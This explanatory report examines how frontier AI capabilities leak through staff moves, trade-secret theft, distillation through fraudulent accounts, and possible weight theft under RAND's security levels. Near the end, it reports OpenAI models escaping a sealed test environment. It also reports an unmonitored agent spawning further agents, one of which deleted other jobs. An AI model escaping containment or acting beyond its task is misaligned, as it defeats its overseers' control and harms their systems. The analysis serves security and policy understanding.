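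High pay doesn't prove that the best researchers are hundreds of times more skilled than others. In Epoch AI's example, a laboratory has enough computing power to run ten large experiments at once. A very good researcher learns something useful from two of them, and an outstanding one from three. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they would learn from the same two. The outstanding researcher can therefore earn far more for a modest advantage, especially when one improvement reaches a billion users.

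A training recipe is hard to keep secret when people change jobs. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 people at a laboratory know an important trick, and each has a 10% chance of joining a rival in a given year. The chance that at least one of them joins a rival is about 73% within three months and 99.5% within a year. If a rival instead needs ten of them to reproduce what the group can do, the chance that at least ten leave within a year is about 2.5%, and all ten would have to choose the same rival.

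The second figure is too low for real laboratories, because people often leave together and a rich company can try to hire a whole team. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk's company xAI complained about eight employees who had moved to OpenAI at around the same time. California, where many leading laboratories are based, also generally refuses to enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor.

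### Linwei Ding and Xuechen Li

American law forbids departing employees to take trade secrets. Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, uploaded more than 2,000 confidential pages to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages covered the hardware, including chip designs, and the software of the data centres where Google trains large models. A Chinese start-up was recruiting Ding at the time, and in 2023 he founded his own company in Shanghai. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

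Ding was arrested in March 2024, 22 months after the first uploads. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)).

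Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing. In October the US government imposed sanctions on his company, on the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus, and on three of MiraclePlus's funds and affiliates.

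The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Yet Ding copied documents for about a year. There is no public sign that his company built the supercomputer, which would have needed thousands of chips and a large team as well as the documents.

The case against Xuechen Li concerned the training of models more directly. Li had helped train xAI's chatbot, Grok. xAI alleged that he took its secrets in July 2025, after he had accepted a job at OpenAI and sold $7 million of xAI stock. In September, Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred him from discussing generative AI with anyone at OpenAI. The order was to last until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025). Li denies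 wrongdoing, and OpenAI says he never worked there. xAI's suit against him was still active in June 2026.

xAI's separate suit against OpenAI failed. Lin dismissed it in February 2026, allowed xAI to amend it, and dismissed it for good in June. The amended version relied on a presentation that Li had given while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin ruled that asking candidates about their past work is routine, and that a different ruling could make employers liable whenever they did so (Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026)). At an earlier stage she had said that xAI's theory came close to punishing "mere possession" of a secret, according to Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit*.

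Trade-secret law works best against people who copy files. Someone who remembers that a method failed, or which of three settings worked, can take that knowledge to a rival without leaving a record. It is also hard to prove that a rival used a secret, because a model's weights don't show which ideas went into its training. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, treats this as a central difficulty for companies that sue. Court records therefore probably miss most of the know-how that moves between laboratories.

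### China's travel restrictions

China has tried to stop people from leaving instead of suing them afterwards. According to *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026), it had long restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, university researchers and staff of state-owned companies. In early 2026 it began requiring leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before going abroad.

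The sale of the start-up Manus had added to officials' fears of losing people and technology. Chinese entrepreneurs had developed Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a computer, and moved the business to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December for about $2 billion. The purchase would have given an American company the product, the code and the team behind them without any theft.

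In March 2026 Chinese authorities reportedly barred Manus's chief executive from leaving the country, and the government eventually ordered Meta to undo its purchase of the company. New rules on outbound investment followed in June. They cover sending staff to work abroad, giving technical guidance across borders and arranging training abroad, according to Washinmura's *Following Manus Controversy, China Issues New Strict Regulations on Outbound Investment* (2026). Founders can therefore no longer assume that moving a company to Singapore will prevent the Chinese government from controlling its know-how.

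On 31 July the State Council, China's cabinet, announced general rules on entering and leaving the country, which took effect on 15 September. They let ministries stop a Chinese citizen from leaving if the person has broken export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger "industrial security or technological security", according to a translation edited by Sinocism. The same article of the rules limits exit bans for two other kinds of offence to three years, but sets no limit for this one.

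Lawyers and analysts disagree about how broad the power is. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026) reads it as requiring an actual violation, so officials may not stop people merely because of their occupation or employer. They must also give written notice of the facts. In *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), the Japanese export-control body CISTEC interprets the rules as also allowing bans where nobody has broken a specific law, as long as national security may be at risk. The wording favours Han Kun's reading. But a political scientist told AFP, in *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), that officials could define such offences vaguely and adjust them easily.

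If Han Kun is right, the published rules don't explain the travel approvals required of staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek, since those depend on a person's job. The approvals seem to belong to a separate, largely unpublished system. In late September officials reportedly extended it to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, who now need permission even for short trips. This comes from Bloomberg's anonymous sources, as summarised in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

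China may not have used its published power to impose exit bans yet. The Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026) looked for cases and had found none by 6 November. But China doesn't publicise these bans, and people often learn of one only when they try to travel.

### A modern version of the 1719 act?

Britain's ban on emigrating artisans had a similar purpose, but it worked differently.

| | Britain, from 1719 | China, 2026 |
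|---|---|---|
| People covered | Skilled artisans in general | Citizens who break technology rules; reportedly also selected AI and chip staff and some families |
| Offence | Recruiting an artisan for work abroad, or staying abroad after an official warning | Breaking technology rules in a way that may endanger security; selected staff reportedly need approval to travel |
| Enforcement | Oaths at the customs house and complaints to magistrates | Passport checks at the border |
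| Main consequence | Fines and prison for recruiters; loss of property and legal status for emigrants | Refusal of permission to leave |

China's travel restrictions on engineers should be much easier to enforce than Britain's were on skilled workers. Samuel Slater, a spinner, could leave Britain posing as a farmer because customs officers had no list of spinners and no way to confirm who he was. Chinese border officers can check a passport against a list of names. Britain could also do little to an emigrant who owned no property, but a Chinese engineer whose spouse and children need permission to travel has a strong reason to return.

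China's restrictions may have side effects similar to those of Britain's law. Bloomberg's report suggests that ambitious specialists may now choose to go abroad early in their careers, before officials consider them important, as Slater did at 21. The restrictions may also discourage emigrants from coming home. A researcher in California who might have returned to Beijing for a few years must now consider whether they could leave again. China has more to lose from this than Britain did, since most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions already stay there, according to Epoch AI.

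The travel restrictions also protect only part of what Chinese laboratories know, because DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, along with detailed reports on how they trained them. Foreign rivals can read these reports without hiring anybody. Stopping the researchers from travelling makes sense mainly if officials believe that the reports leave out the most valuable know-how, or that the researchers' next ideas will be worth more than the ones they have published.

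People can share AI know-how without emigrating. An eighteenth-century dyer had to stand beside the vat to pass on his skill, but an AI engineer can help with a failing training run over a video call. Passport checks can't stop such calls, though the authorities may be able to monitor them.

### Common property or scarce skill?

SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* argues that training recipes soon become widely known. It divides the history of language models into eras, each of which began when a leading laboratory made an important advance and moved ahead. Competitors then worked out what it had done, copied it and closed the gap. On this view "nothing stays secret forever", and only how long each secret lasts is uncertain.

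Epoch AI doubts that copying is enough to make up for having a tenth of the computing power. Even a laboratory that learned a rival's whole method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. The leading laboratories can also copy ideas from smaller ones. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs. They could skip most of those experiments if a complete recipe were freely available. But some of the experiments are presumably attempts to find something new, so the computing power they use doesn't show how much of the recipe the developers lack.

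xAI provides some support for both views. Musk founded it in 2023 with 11 others, several of whom had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and gave it an enormous amount of computing power. Within about two years its Grok 4 was competing with the best models, so experienced staff had brought enough know-how to catch up quickly. However, Epoch AI suspects that Grok 3 and Grok 4 performed poorly for the computing power that went into them. By June 2026 all 11 co-founders had left, and Musk had said that xAI "was not built right first time around", according to The Next Web's *Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026). Hiring people from the leading laboratories was evidently not enough to recreate an organisation that worked as well as theirs.

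Strong evidence shows that individual methods spread within months, at least among laboratories that already have good researchers and plenty of chips. These laboratories copied o1 much as steelmakers in Sheffield copied crucible steel. An outsider without such staff might fail even with the complete recipe, more like the French steelmakers.

Expertise in the largest training runs also spreads slowly because few people get to practise. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, or one every three hours. A laboratory whose 160 chips failed at the same rate would need almost 15 years to see as many. Its engineers could read every published report and still have little experience of keeping a large run going. AI models that do research may supply some of the missing judgement. If they don't, a country that can't get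 enough chips will also struggle to train people to use them, unless it can hire engineers who learned elsewhere.

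## How much of a model can be copied through its public service?

Even if a developer keeps its weights secure and its staff loyal, a rival can copy some of its model's abilities through the public service. In distillation, the rival collects a large number of the model's answers and trains its own model on them, without ever receiving the weights or the training recipe.

### What the answers pass on

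A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. After "The capital of Australia is", it might give "Canberra" 95% and "Sydney" 3%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. In the original form of distillation, a "student" model learns to match all the probabilities of a stronger "teacher". Customers of a public service don't see enough of the probabilities to do this. Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that customers have to save the teacher's text and train the student to produce similar text.

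A student model can still learn a lot from the teacher's text alone. If the teacher writes out a 5,000-token solution to a maths problem, the student can learn from every token, whereas an answer key would give the student only the final number. The student picks up the teacher's style, the steps the teacher tends to try and how the teacher checks its work. The teacher can also write practice problems or grade the student's attempts.

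In January 2025, DeepSeek gave a public demonstration with its own R1 reasoning model by training smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. The table shows some of the scores, which Anson Ho collected for Epoch AI. AIME and MATH contain competition maths problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
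|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Large student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Small student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The small student came fairly close to R1 on MATH, but on GPQA it scored little above the 25% expected from guessing. One likely reason is that a student can imitate a method for solving maths problems, while GPQA's science questions also require many facts, which a small model has less room to store. The MATH scores overstate what the students learned from R1, because the Qwen models could already solve many of those problems.

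A rival mostly fails to copy abilities it doesn't sample. If it collects only programming answers, it learns little about how the teacher model handles legal questions. Even on the sampled tasks, the results are unpredictable, and Lambert notes that researchers have often seen a teacher's answers make a student model worse. The answers also reveal almost nothing about how the teacher was trained, much as an imported bar of steel didn't show French steelmakers how hot the furnace had been.

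In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford compares distillation to taking apart a competitor's product. A mechanic who dismantled a smuggled spinning mule could see every part but had to work out what each one did. A company distilling a model doesn't see its parts, but it can buy as many demonstrations as it likes, on any subject, and train its own model on them. As with other kinds of training, nobody at the company has to understand the demonstrations.

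Taking apart a product you bought honestly is generally legal. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, similarly argues that distillation isn't theft of a model. Copyright doesn't normally protect text written by a machine, and ordinary answers are hardly a trade secret when any customer can get them. Distillers have a weaker legal position if they use false identities to get access. Osmonbekov (2026) says that American export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation.

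### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026 OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees were systematically collecting its models' answers, according to Just Security. On 23 February Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

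In a letter dated 10 June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of running a larger campaign through almost 25,000 accounts from 22 April to 5 June, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The last column of the table uses Lambert's rough assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets | Estimated tokens |
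|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically sensitive questions | 1.5 to 4 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of tools and computers, vision | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of tools | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Not given in Reuters' account | 290 to 720 billion |

For comparison, Lambert's team trained Olmo 3 on about 20 billion tokens of this kind of data, so MiniMax and Alibaba would have had far more than they needed for a serious attempt. Lambert considers DeepSeek's share negligible for a frontier model, although it is close to the 4 billion tokens DeepSeek used to teach the Qwen models.

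Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from technical records, which it hasn't published. It caught MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still training the model that would use the data. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. The escape lag can therefore be as short as a day for the abilities a distiller targets.

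In April, a White House official sent federal agencies a memo alleging "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", mostly based in China, to steal AI secrets (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published a much more detailed advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies say DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies present no direct evidence that the Chinese government directed the campaigns.

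Some of the dates in the advisory are hard to reconcile. It says DeepSeek used twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Eight of them came out after the original R1, and one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wasn't released until September 2025. The eight may have contributed to later updates of R1 and V3, but not to the original versions that made the company famous. The agencies also call DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had already said that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments.

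The advisory also says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 came out on 9 June and was then offline for 18 days, and Kimi K3 was available by mid-August. Moonshot would have had at most about seven weeks to collect Fable's answers, train on them and release Kimi K3. If the agencies are right, those answers probably went into the last stages of training, after Moonshot had built most of the model.

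None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and said the country's progress came from self-reliance (ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026)). The commerce ministry defended distillation as a common and neutral technique, said American companies had distilled many Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese firms (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)). The state-run Global Times complained that the agencies had provided no evidence (Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

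The ministry is right that the practice is common. According to Sokhansanj, Elon Musk testified in his case against OpenAI that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally distil one another's models. But the ministry's statement, as Xinhua reports it, doesn't address whether the six companies used fraudulent accounts.

### How much of China's progress does it explain?

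In the advisory, the agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategies. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That is good evidence that the companies found the data useful, but it doesn't show how much worse their models would have been without it.

In an April 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, Ho considers how a developer with a tenth of its rivals' computing power could keep up. A strategy closes the gap only if it helps the developer with less computing power more than it helps its rivals, and Ho doubts that inventing or copying methods does. Distillation favors the trailing developer more, since the developer with the best model has less to learn from anyone else's.

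Ho estimates that distillation makes up for a several-fold shortage of computing power, but probably not a tenfold one. For example, if distillation cut the computing power needed by a factor of three, a developer with a tenth of a rival's computing power would still be behind by a factor of about three. Ho acknowledges that the evidence is thin. Olmo 3 beat other open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. People preferred GPT-5 to the much cheaper GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of knowledge. OpenAI could also use its own models' full output probabilities for distillation, which a rival can't.

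The main argument for a smaller effect is that most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into the model's own attempts at problems, which another model's answers can't replace. A researcher at the AI company Zyphra argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that distilled answers mostly provide a starting point for this training.

A model's starting ability can matter a great deal when it trains on hard problems. Suppose it makes 64 attempts at each problem. With a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, it will solve only about 6% of the problems at least once and learn nothing useful from the rest. If distillation first raises that chance to 5%, it will solve about 96%. But a developer can also start with easier problems, allow more attempts or use solutions written by human experts. The Zyphra researcher says Chinese companies could hire plenty of such experts and use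 American models mainly because the models are cheaper.

DeepSeek's own work supports this. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to start from. That version scored 71.0% on AIME, compared with 79.8% for the finished R1, but its reasoning was harder to read and sometimes mixed languages. Its base model was probably trained on some chatbot answers from the web, so even this version may have had some help from other models.

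Z.ai's models are the most disputed case. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8". Z.ai did not respond. SecureWorld reports that the September advisory names the same two models as Z.ai's sources. The advisory makes it more likely that Z.ai used those models' answers, but not that GLM-5.2 owes most of its ability to them.

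Test results don't settle the question either. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2 did much worse than Claude Opus 4.6 on a new programming test, although Z.ai had ranked it above the later Opus 4.7 on standard ones. One would expect this from a student model that had learned only the sampled tasks, but a developer that trained too narrowly for well-known tests would get the same result without distilling anything. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) cites the cybersecurity skills of the earlier GLM-5.1 as a counterexample to the White House's view that distilled models fall short of their teachers.

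Lambert gives distillation less credit for the newest models. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (February 2026), Lambert thought distillation probably explained much of how open models kept up, but expected it to matter less as reinforcement learning grew. In an August article on Z.ai's next model, *GLM-5.3*, Lambert credited the company's skill, its larger range of practice problems and its habit of releasing models within days of finishing them. American companies often test their models for months before release, which makes the Chinese models look closer to the frontier than they are.

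### An experiment that would settle it

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, has said there is a lack of good quantitative analysis of how much distillation contributes. Sokhansanj wants CAISI to study this question before Congress passes stronger laws.

A direct test would train three copies of one base model: one on answers from a leading closed model, one on the same amount of text by human experts, and one on its own best attempts. All three would then get the same reinforcement learning and take new tests, in the subjects the closed model's answers had covered and in others. The researchers would measure how much more computing the second and third copies needed to catch up with the first. If they needed 10% more, distillation would be little more than a convenience, but if they needed five times as much, the agencies' description would be about right.

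The base model would have to be large, because results from small student models may not apply to frontier models. Its training text would also have to predate late 2022 or be carefully filtered, because the web now contains many chatbot answers.

Anthropic could run a cheaper test if it kept the 13 million exchanges it attributes to MiniMax. MiniMax publishes the weights of many of its models, so Anthropic could train an older one on those exchanges and see how much it improved. This would measure the value of the exchanges, which is now a guess, though it would leave out whatever MiniMax added through its own reinforcement learning.

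### What secrecy can still protect

A distilled model can overtake the model it learned from, because its developer can add improvements of its own. Lambert thinks this happened inside Anthropic, when a mid-sized Claude Sonnet model trained partly on outputs from the larger Opus became the company's best. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent overlooked this possibility when he said in September that because Chinese companies distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us". Soviet computer makers did stay behind as long as they only copied IBM.

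Developers can make their models' answers less useful for training. Google stopped showing customers Gemini's full reasoning, probably for this reason, according to Lambert. The three agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. The Next Web warns that customers wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing it.

Keeping a model off the market protects it better but forgoes the revenue from selling it. Even then, a rival can learn from the developer's weaker public models. In its letter about Alibaba, Anthropic warned that distillation could help China reach the abilities of Mythos Preview, a more advanced model. A developer that sells its best model can still keep the weights and the recipe secret, but the abilities customers value most will start to leak on the day of release, because rivals will try to copy those first.

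## How likely is it that frontier weights are stolen?

Stealing a model's weights would give a rival all of the model's abilities at once, including any that the developer has never offered to customers, whereas distillation gives only some of them. No government or developer has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. This is limited reassurance, because developers can't keep out a capable state and the public can't expect to hear about a theft.

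### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of the risk uses a scale from a RAND (2024) report led by Sella Nevo. Each level describes the attackers that a developer at that level should be able to stop. RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government for the report.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | It should stop amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random. |
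| SL2 | It should stop most professional hackers who are looking for an easy target. |
| SL3 | It should stop criminal gangs, industrial spies and disloyal employees. |
| SL4 | It should stop most routine operations by leading intelligence agencies, which can run more than 100 a year. |
| SL5 | It should stop most of the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. |

RAND says that systems at the first four security levels would "likely" stop these attackers, but it says only that someone could plausibly claim that SL5 systems would. In 2024, it thought SL5 was not yet achievable.

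The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the upper levels. Some thought the measures for SL3 were enough to stop anyone, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The upper levels are therefore a compromise between informed opinions, and nobody has measured how well they work.

RAND recommends two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a 30% chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them would be 9% at SL3, 0.8% at SL4 and less than 0.01% at SL5. Real layers often share staff and suppliers, so they are less independent than this calculation assumes.

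*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) adapts the scale to training methods and other research findings. These are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and an employee can reveal one in a short conversation.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that this was "well below what you need" against a state like China. Reuters could not verify the report.

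Anthropic objected that RAND made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is fair, since an outsider can't see how well a company's controls work in practice and could rate them too low or too high. But Anthropic's own risk report, published in August 2026, supports the main conclusion. According to a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company designed its protections to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. Anthropic treats sophisticated insiders, and states using novel attack methods, as out of scope, and adds that no frontier developer can yet stop them.

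RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so excluding sophisticated insiders could explain a rating just below SL3. Full access might have changed Anthropic's rating slightly in either direction, but a rating of SL4 would still have been very unlikely.

The August report lists ten measures that protect the weights, including a rule that two people must approve access. Anthropic redacted its caveats about six of the ten and didn't say which six. The redactions may keep useful information from attackers, but they also make it hard for outsiders to judge the measures.

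AI companies have been preparing for spies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and walled off parts of its offices. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to look for risks among its own employees, and has told investors that people had applied for jobs under false identities. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter the building that houses its most advanced AI laboratory.

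States also have growing reasons to try to steal weights. Two days before the Financial Times report, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threatened widely used encryption. A government that obtained those discoveries, or a model that could repeat them, might be able to read other countries' secrets. According to Anthropic's August report, stealing weights also becomes more attractive as developers make distillation harder.

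### Thefts and near misses so far

RAND counts at least one leading model, and perhaps two, that had leaked irretrievably by 2024. It cites the leaks of LLaMA in 2023 and Miqu in 2024. In both cases the developer had already given copies to outsiders, so neither leak shows how hard it is to steal weights that a company keeps on its own systems.

Several security failures at frontier AI companies came to light in 2026. In April, in the first of these, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic gained access to models they were not supposed to use, though nobody took any weights. They could use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off the access within 90 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

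Rao (2026) reports in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that participants in a bug-hunting programme used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI's ChatGPT in September. Such programmes reward people for finding security flaws so that companies can fix them.

In October, AI agents run by the security start-up Cathedral broke into Anthropic's business systems. Cathedral said the agents got in within 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion and said it had exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations with its models. It also said that Cathedral had exaggerated the danger and broken the rules for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research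 standards.

On 9 October police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. The engineer pleaded not guilty. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). A hidden microphone could pick up research plans, whose loss Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rate as serious in itself, but it could not copy the weights, which take up more than a terabyte.

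These incidents exposed things other than the weights, such as business records, access to a running model and private conversations. That is mild evidence that companies guard the weights more closely than they guard those other things. We can infer little from these incidents about attacks by states, because none of the intruders is known to have had a state's resources or to have been trying to get the weights.

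AI models have become a security risk themselves. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company now has to guard against its own models breaking out of its systems, as well as against outsiders using AI to break in. RAND's 2024 scale counts only people as insiders.

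### Why silence is weak evidence

A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so the developer can discover the theft only from a tip or from its records of who accessed the file and what data left its systems.

Those records have gaps. ai.rud.is describes a case in which an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. The company was not monitoring that employee's use of AI. The agent started further agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic found out only because the jobs disappeared, so less disruptive behaviour might have gone unnoticed.

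Most intrusions by skilled, persistent groups go undiscovered for years, according to RAND. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Soviet spying at Los Alamos came to light only after the Soviet Union had its bomb. A developer that detected a theft might also keep quiet to help investigators or protect its reputation.

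The lack of reported thefts is only weak evidence that thefts are rare, as a rough calculation shows. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have guarded closed models since early 2023, and xAI since its founding later that year, for a total of about 15 developer-years. If each developer had an 18% chance per year of losing its weights to a state, and every theft became public, the chance of hearing about none in that time would be 0.82^15, or about 5%. The true rate would therefore probably be lower than 18%. But if only one theft in five became public, a rate of 90% a year would give the same 5% chance of hearing about none.

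Chinese companies have collected billions of tokens from the best American models through fraudulent accounts. This is an indirect sign that they don't have those models' weights, because they would have had less reason to collect the tokens if they did. But an intelligence service might not share a stolen model with private companies, just as Kurchatov hid stolen American papers from most of his own scientists.

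### What forecasters expected

The two best-known forecasts give dates instead of probabilities. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* in June 2024 that American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs behind human-level AI to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months. By the end of that period, in June 2026, Chinese developers had learned to build reasoning models like OpenAI's o1, but apparently through their own research, published work and distillation. The forecast is hard to score because Aschenbrenner didn't say which breakthroughs would count, and because the public record would look much the same if spying had succeeded.

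*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a more specific scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain. The company reaches SL3 by the middle of 2026, and China steals the weights of its best model in February 2027. The first part was close to what happened, since the reviews of December 2026 put the two leading companies at or just below SL3. The theft isn't due yet. In the scenario, OpenBrain detects it immediately, but at first only the company's leaders and a few dozen officials know, so the public might hear nothing in February even if events followed the story exactly.

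*AI 2027* describes one possible path in detail, so the theft it depicts doesn't imply that theft is more likely than not. One way to estimate the probability is to multiply the chance that a state makes a serious attempt by the chance that the attempt succeeds.

SL3 isn't meant to stop even a routine operation by a leading intelligence agency, so a determined attempt against a developer at that level could well succeed. It is harder to estimate how often states try. They have other targets, and a failed attempt may lead the developer to improve its security. If a developer faces a 20% chance of a serious attempt in a year, and a quarter of such attempts succeed, the yearly chance of theft is 5%. If the figures are 40% and one half, it is 20%, the same rate that the Defense Science Board's guess implies for military secrets.

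A reasonable guess is therefore that each leading developer has a 5% to 20% chance per year of having its weights stolen, though this could easily be wrong in either direction. Over three years, the chance for a particular developer is 14% to 49%. A state that wants a frontier model needs to steal from only one developer, and the chance that at least one of four loses its weights in that time is 46% to 93%. The group figures are somewhat too high if the developers share weaknesses, because thefts would then tend to happen together.

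### What stronger security costs

Anthropic has given an unusually clear account of what one round of security improvements required. In early April 2026 it decided that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training, and stopped work on most new product features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. Among other changes, Anthropic cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

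The engineers' time was not very expensive by the industry's standards. If 150 of them each cost $1 million a year and worked on this for three months, the total was about $38 million, less than Meta has reportedly offered individual researchers. The delay to products and research probably cost more. Even after this work, Anthropic's August report put capable states out of scope.

Limiting how fast data can leave a server may be a cheap further protection, because weight files are very large and the text a model writes is very small. If a server produces 10,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, and its owner limits all outgoing data to that speed, GLM-5.2's 1.51 terabytes of weights would take about 14 months to copy out, compared with about three hours and 20 minutes over a one-gigabit connection. RAND's experts disagreed about this measure too. Some considered it extremely useful and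 nearly free, while others expected it to fail and to get in the way of legitimate work.

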